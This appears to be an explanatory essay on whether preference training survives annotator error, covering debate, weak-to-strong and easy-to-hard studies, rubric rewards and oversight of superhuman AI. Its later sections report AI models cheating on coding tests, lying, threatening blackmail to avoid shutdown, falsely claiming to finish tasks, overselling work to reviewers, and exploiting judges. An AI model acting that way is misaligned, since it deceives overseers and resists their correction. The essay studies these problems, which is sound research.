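Decomposition splits a task into parts that annotators can judge. Suppose a research report rests on 20 claims, and an annotator judges each one correctly 95% of the time. She will judge all 20 correctly only 36% of the time. If five such annotators vote independently on each claim, the majority will be right about all 20 98% of the time. Voting works here because annotators do better than chance on every claim, but it will not catch a flaw in how the claims fit together.

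Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured accuracy before and after help. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know well. About half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate. In a separate condition, it acted as a single adviser that argued for one assigned answer, whether or not that answer was right. AI models also served as judges:

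| Judge | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The change for people with a single adviser and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 after debate could be due to chance, but the other changes were statistically significant. Debate raised people's average accuracy from below chance to above it, which is what the majority condition requires, but most people may still have been wrong about some of the claims. Letting people discuss the debate in groups did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

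Discussion among AI judges could spread errors. Carro and colleagues prompted some judges with true beliefs and others with false ones. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models, although such panels can also share many errors, as Kohli's nine judges did.

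The single adviser may be an unfairly weak comparison, because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this by letting a strong model propose its own solution to a coding or logic problem. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong answers, and the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. A policy can exploit false positives, so a critic may also weaken the incentive to mislead.

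In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. It was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when it took part, the judge checked the solution much less often and treated the critic's objections as evidence in themselves. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that a single critique helped as much as a longer exchange, which would make this kind of help cheaper.

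Experiments on practical work also suggest that AI help should give people something to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. An assistant that cited the documents raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24–34%. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers given search results and selected evidence reached 73.3% accuracy, significantly higher than without help. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence, or a debate, did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because these helped when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong.

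In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, those who received "evaluative" help, which lays out evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one, were right 28 percentage points more often than those who received a conventional explanation of the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that people are hard to help when they already know an AI's answer and know that it is usually right.

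Help from an AI judge can also make annotators' errors less independent, because everyone who reads its findings may repeat its recurring mistakes. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers looked for mistakes in AI-generated video advertisements. They marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average when they could not see an AI judge's findings, and a majority marked it as wrong in 58% of the same scenes when the findings were on screen. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and there is no answer key to show which is more accurate.

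Most of these studies measured judgement on fixed sets of outputs, not during training. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides the first evidence that debate training leads to less exploitation of the judge than ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

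### Training only where labels are good

Developers can also leave out the comparisons that annotators judge badly, train on the rest and hope that the model applies what it has learned to harder tasks, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. The training data then contain no comparisons that most annotators get wrong, but developers have no labels to check directly whether the model behaves well on the tasks they left out.

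Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles, setting the upper limit at various Elo ratings between 800 and 1300. These ratings reflect how hard people find the puzzles. On average, the models did better on the full test set than before training, and they often improved even on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before and sometimes slightly worse. Every training label was correct, so label errors cannot explain this result.

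Later results were more favourable. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used science questions, school mathematics and general-knowledge trivia. They measured

(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where the terms are accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data and with no training. Easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain from hard data. For example, high-school questions were almost as useful as college questions for improving answers to college questions. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data draw out knowledge the model already has. The measure does not show how large the gain was. If hard data raise accuracy from 50% to 55%, easy data can recover 90% of the gain by adding 4.5 points.

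In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the reward model. They trained it on the three easier levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, partly by having it check each step of a solution, and then used it to score answers to problems from the two harder levels. Reinforcement learning with these scores brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 34.0% on a test covering all levels, compared with 31.4% for a model of the same size trained to imitate solutions from every level. Sun and colleagues argue that judging generalises better than solving because it is easier. If so, preference training may go further beyond annotators' competence than imitation can.

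Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more sceptical. They sorted the questions in six datasets into ten difficulty levels, based on how thousands of language models had answered them, and trained models on one level at a time. The models improved most on neighbouring levels. On distant levels, they sometimes did worse than before training.

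The conflict may come partly from the definition of difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues found that such measures barely correlate with what models find hard. Label quality depends on whether people can judge a comparison, and some comparisons that people cannot judge may be easy for a model. Generalisation should be most reliable on those comparisons and least reliable on tasks that are hard for both people and models, as the most difficult chess puzzles probably were. Either way, researchers could measure success only because they had the answers to the hard questions.

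A developer also has to know which comparisons are easy. Annotators' confidence is an uncertain guide, since crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed the most errors in the outputs that sounded most certain. Even when confidence tracks accuracy, selecting labels by it may not help much. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of labels a weak model was most confident about. This improved the student model trained on them when about 60% of all the labels were right, but stopped helping once 70–80% were right.

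### Checking a sample with trusted labels

A small number of trusted labels can expose a shared error that agreement between annotators does not reveal. Suppose annotators are right only 30% of the time on some kind of comparison. If an expert labels 100 of these comparisons correctly and the developer compares each label with one annotator's, about 70 will differ, give or take 5, which is clear evidence that the annotators are doing worse than chance.

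The developer has to check the right comparisons. If these comparisons make up a tenth of the dataset, a random sample needs about 1,000 pairs to include 100 of them. A developer who doesn't separate them from the rest will see only an average error of 25%, which looks tolerable. Sampling according to a suspected shortcut requires checking fewer pairs. For instance, the developer can choose pairs in which one answer is much longer or more confident than the other. Hosking and colleagues found the crowdworkers' mistake because their careful checks compared error rates by tone.

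Checks require more expert labels when the expert is also unsure. An expert who is right 65% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the annotators', will disagree with them on about 56% of these comparisons instead of 70%. The distance from 50% shrinks from 20 points to 6, so the developer needs about 11 times as many expert labels for equally strong evidence. If the expert relies on the same shortcut as the annotators, their labels will wrongly appear to be good.

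Experts can also find that a question has no clear answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of correct and flawed solutions that experts examined. The experts marked 382 of 396 graduate-level science items as reliable, but only 222 of 319 adversarially chosen medical items and 120 of 192 items on Lojban, a constructed language. Experts also identified the errors in the flawed solutions, so researchers can check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the actual error or has reached the right verdict for a bad reason, which may not work next time.

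A developer with a limited budget has to choose between many cheap labels and fewer good ones. When errors are random, the square law implies that one label with a 10% flip rate carries as much information as 4 labels with a 30% flip rate, or 64 with a 45% flip rate. No number of labels with a 70% flip rate can replace it. The developer can also spend the budget on labels for easier questions. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data could produce better results on hard questions than training on hard data, if the hard labels contained more errors or were so expensive that the developer could afford fewer.

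A check made before training can go out of date, because the policy may move towards outputs that annotators misjudge. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments suggest that occasionally using a perfect checker during training can restore much of the lost accuracy, though for some errors it had to be used on every second step.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used continuing checks to estimate error rates during training on mathematics. If the developer knows the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR), the corrected reward is

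(reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

which on average equals the true reward, provided the two rates add up to less than 1 and do not depend on what an answer contains. A variant that changes the training update needs only the false negative rate. To estimate it, Cai and colleagues sent a random share of the rejected answers to a small AI checker and counted how many it accepted. Accuracy came close to that of training with the true error rates. But they rechecked only rejected answers and treated approved ones as correct, so their checks could not find the false positives that a policy learns to exploit.

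## Whether the success of present training is evidence about superhuman systems

Preference training works although annotators often make mistakes, which can seem a good reason to expect it to work on superhuman systems too. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Annotators already mislabel many comparisons.
2. Training on their labels produces useful models anyway.
3. As tasks get harder, annotators will mislabel more comparisons.
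4. Training should therefore still work, with some loss of quality.

The last step assumes that the extra mistakes will be of the same kind as the present ones. Suppose annotators now mislabel 20% of every kind of pair, and harder tasks raise the average to 35%. If the rate is 35% on every kind of pair, the better output still gets most of the labels, and by the square law four times as many labels will make up the difference. But the average is also 35% if the rate stays at 20% on three-quarters of the pairs and rises to 80% on the rest. On those remaining pairs, extra labels only make training favour the worse output more reliably.

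The success of present training cannot show whether it will still work when annotators cannot judge the task, if people have mostly observed that success on comparisons they can judge. One person may believe that training tolerates errors of every kind, and another that it needs most annotators to choose correctly on each comparison. Both expect training to work where annotators usually choose correctly, so seeing it work there gives neither a reason to change their mind.

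### A small loss or a catastrophe

Zack Davis raised the issue in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue between two invented characters. Simplicia is hopeful about current training methods, while Doomimir expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Doomimir argues that people who reward actions that look good to them will make mistakes, and that training will then favour a system that works out how to earn the reward over one that shares people's goals. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but cannot reconcile it with the MNIST experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, in which a network learned well from twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings would not cause "a small performance reduction, rather than … death". Doomimir says that he has empirical evidence, but the dialogue ends before he can present it.

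Simplicia says that the network does well as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Biased ratings can break that condition on some comparisons while meeting it on others.

In the comments, a reader cited what they considered the standard answer, item 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings will therefore also predict these errors, including the high scores that raters give to outputs that cause them to err. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised these ratings would kill the people who gave them.

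The experiments with weak supervisors support the first part of this answer, since models sometimes learn systematic errors. The lethal conclusion also depends on the word "perfectly". In the comments, Simplicia accepts that searching all possible programs for the one that earns the most reward would find a program whose only goal is to seize the reward. But real training starts from a pretrained model, changes it by a limited amount and stops early, and she thinks these details may matter a great deal.

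A reader writing as Doomimir replied that raters are so easy to exploit that even a system far from perfect could do it. His example is a video that shows only an offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. Simplicia answered that when she asked GPT-4 for ways to get good ratings, paying raters was one of the eight it listed, yet it does not offer bribes. Doomimir explained that bribes and threats do not work because raters know the model cannot carry them out. Better tricks are harder to notice; a model can repeat a falsehood that raters and developers both believe, cite sources that nobody has time to check, or recommend a choice whose harms appear years later.

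If Doomimir is right, the absence of obvious failures is weak evidence. Simplicia mainly hopes that developers can study their models and fix what goes wrong, but they can fix only what they notice. She cites the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues. Doomimir points out that these used human ratings to decide when the summaries got worse, so they could not have detected summaries that misled the raters. This is a fair reason not to be reassured by the experiments, but it does not show that hidden failures are common.

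### Disagreement over the experiments

Other readers argued about whether published results had already refuted item 20. One pointed out that the structured noise of Rolnick and colleagues was regular and did little harm. Someone replied that the correct label had never been less common than a false one, and that accuracy fell to about 50% when the two were tied. A network that assigns a 20% chance of "7" to an image of a 1 will still answer "1", because it reports only the most probable label. This explanation is incomplete because accuracy in some of the experiments fell well before the labels were tied, perhaps because the networks had too little data to average out the noise.

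The readers also disagreed about the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues. One estimated from the graphs that, on a typical language task, the supervisor was right 60% of the time. The student agreed with about 90% of its correct labels and 70% of its wrong ones. The student was therefore wrong on

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 70% = 6% + 28% = 34%

of the questions, and the reader blamed the 28 points on copying. Another objected that a student trained on correct labels would also have missed some of those questions, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If it would have missed 30% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong, for example, those would make up 0.4 × 30% = 12 of the 28 points, and copying would account for only the other 16.

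A further comment suggested a third outcome, besides the small loss and the catastrophe that Simplicia's question considers. A developer who stops training early enough can probably prevent a strong model from getting worse under a weak supervisor, but may have to stop so early that the model hardly improves. The model would then perform far below its ability on the tasks that people cannot judge.

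### Reasons for optimism

People can often check work they could not have done themselves. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, treated this as a general principle. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can choose between phones they could not build. Leike acknowledged exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. But he expected the principle to hold for research, partly because researchers would otherwise struggle to convince one another of good ideas.

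Even if checking is easier than producing, it may still be too hard. If checking a program is always half as hard as writing it, people can check programs only up to twice as difficult as the hardest they could write. Leike himself expected AI progress to keep raising the difficulty of the tasks that models attempt, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. RLHF should start to fail once models attempt tasks that people can't reliably evaluate.

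Leike proposed training an AI assistant on tasks that people can judge unaided, using it to help them judge harder tasks, training a better assistant on those, and so on. It is hard to know when to trust the assistant. A model may be better than its evaluators at identifying which tasks are too hard for them to judge, and may behave well only on the others. Leike also recognised that this kind of training would reward alignment proposals that look good to people but have flaws they would struggle to find.

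In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he said the small gains that Burns and colleagues had found in reward modelling were some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but cautioned that people differ from small models. He also said that people were not yet weak supervisors, because annotators hired to read chatbot answers could usually tell whether the answers were good. On this account, RLHF had succeeded up to then because annotators could still judge the answers, so its success is no evidence about what happens when they cannot.

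The same talk describes how better performance can make checking harder. Leike and his colleagues at OpenAI had a model solve school mathematics problems and gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained the model only to be correct, people became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In another version, the model also had to write solutions that a small verifier would accept, while a second model tried to get wrong solutions accepted. People then judged solutions faster and more accurately, but the model performed well below the level it could have reached. Developers may therefore have to give up some capability to keep outputs easy to check.

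Fresh labels are another reason for optimism. Simplicia mentions a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of each level because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. Annotators can similarly correct a reward model by marking down bad outputs from the latest policy. This repairs mistakes that only the reward model makes, but if annotators also prefer the bad outputs, fresh labels will repeat the mistake.

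Recent experience also suggests that developers can see and fix many failures. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, who now works at Anthropic, recalls that several earlier models cheated on coding tests, lied or were willing to blackmail people to avoid shutdown. Anthropic's models improved greatly over six months of 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour almost disappeared after fairly simple additions to the training data. To measure this, Anthropic has one AI model try to provoke misbehaviour and another judge the resulting transcript. Anthropic also reported that an automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in its mid-2026 model, Mythos 5.

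Leike does not conclude that the problem is solved for superhuman systems. He says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people remains untested. Leike also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, although his team's oversight research focused on them for much of 2025.

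He is optimistic because, he argues, researchers only need to build a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the harder problem of supervising a superintelligence. Because alignment research is their own field, they should be able to read and understand the system's work.

### Mistakes that survive review

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute, argues that using AIs to do alignment research could fail even if the AIs have no hidden aims. The research includes judgements that people make badly, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to the next. Training the AIs on human approval will remove only the mistakes that people notice.

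A simple example shows how this can distort their view of progress. Suppose an AI researcher makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, and training then eliminates each kind at the rate at which reviewers catch it. In the next, equally large batch of work, the numbers are as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
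|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle mistakes | 100 | 90 |
| Mistakes that reviewers catch | 100 | 18 |
| Mistakes that reviewers miss | 100 | 82 |

Training has halved the number of mistakes, a smaller improvement than the 82% fall the reviewers see. The number they miss has fallen by only 18%. The result would be worse if training had also taught the AI researcher new ways to make bad work look convincing.

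Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes a similar pattern in practice, reporting that on tasks that are hard to check, AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it. The systems oversold unfinished work, and their write-ups sometimes persuaded AI reviewers that they had succeeded. The essay attributes this mostly to how developers grade such tasks in reinforcement learning.

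This essay mainly describes one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The author gave a 70% chance that these specific problems would shrink greatly within a year, but thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. The essay does not contradict Anthropic's improving audit results, because an audit for lying or blackmail may not detect a weak research report that looks thorough.

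When AIs do research, their mistakes may also be harder to find than those of human researchers because they are less independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example of ten studies that all suggest a new model is safe. If each had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would be misleading if it were, that chance is at least 5%. AIs with the same weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions, and so are the people who review their work.

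Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. That would expose accidents, such as a lucky random seed, but copies of one model may all make the same misjudgement. A reader replying to his post argues that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field that depends on a few closely related models would lose this protection.

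Researchers in other fields can also correct shared mistakes by testing their ideas against the world. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment lacks a safe equivalent, since people might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement. Nobody can directly count the mistakes that every reviewer missed, so the present failures the paper cites are ones that people caught, including GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29% of samples that it had completed an impossible coding task.

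### How developers reward hard tasks now

The success of current models is evidence for preference training only to the extent that preference labels produced it. Developers' documents show that much of the reward now comes from other sources, though few give details.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases can supply the reward on tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, the Chinese company DeepSeek no longer trains a separate reward model on large numbers of human judgements. Instead, the policy itself judges the answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities. People still supply a small, varied set of annotations, and DeepSeek expects the model to generalise from them by its own reasoning. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but a model that judges its own answers may also approve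 the mistakes it is inclined to make.

Other developers use similar methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, and notes that developers often document these practices only partly. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and coherence. In a Huawei method described in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program checks the criteria it can and an AI judge assesses the rest. The judge is trained on the median verdict of several frontier models, so if most of them make the same mistake, its training treats that mistake as correct.

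American developers have published less detail. Leike says Anthropic used example responses, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling to reduce misbehaviour by AI agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but its section on data and training does not describe the graders.

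Bad labels remain a problem when training uses rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), whose subtitle describes training as robust to erroneous rewards, acknowledges that rubric-based training depends strongly on the verifier's quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a weak verifier gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as a strong one, yet the two made nearly the same mix of mistakes. For example, both often gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. A second judge might therefore miss the same mistakes as the first.

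The policies' answers also became more complete and less factually correct, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. A person who writes a rubric for a task she does not fully understand may similarly leave out what matters most, so human error can affect training even when nobody compares the outputs.

### From checkable work to uncheckable work

A unit test returns the same result whether or not anyone understands the program. If a model trained on such tests writes programs that its developers could not have written, reinforcement learning has taken it past human ability with a mostly correct reward. This is important evidence about what training can achieve, though *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, notes that "verifiable rewards require a verifiable task". The result is only weak evidence about tolerance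 for bad preference labels, because the reward came from tests, not from people who were unable to judge the programs.

Training on checkable tasks could still help indirectly, since a model that learns to reason carefully about mathematics may also reason more carefully about a research plan. Some people expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to carry over in this way. Models already write well, although no program can verify good writing. This could be an example of carry-over, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* offers a different explanation, which is that people can judge writing reliably even if they cannot define what makes it good, so developers can train on feedback about the writing itself.

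*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) fits this explanation. It trained a model on creative writing without human preference data, relying on the model being better at judging stories than at writing them. People preferred the result to the original model's writing 70.5% of the time. Larger models gained more, so the method may become more useful as models improve. But people could tell whether the stories were better by reading them, which they can't do with a safety argument they cannot follow.

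Even if ability carries over from checkable tasks, training on uncheckable ones still needs a source of reward. If that source is approval, a more capable model can earn it by doing better work or by predicting more accurately what its judges will accept. In a long research report, for example, a program can confirm that the cited papers exist and that the code runs, and training on these checks will make the citations and code more reliable. But the main conclusion may still depend on a judgement that annotators cannot assess. Accurate citations and working code would then make the report more convincing whether or not that conclusion is right.

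*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests studying how well training carries over to tasks that people cannot check by using substitutes, such as tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, or research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. These tests could show whether a model trained under weak supervision does good work that its supervisors failed to recognise, but they would cover only problems that some person has been able to solve or judge.
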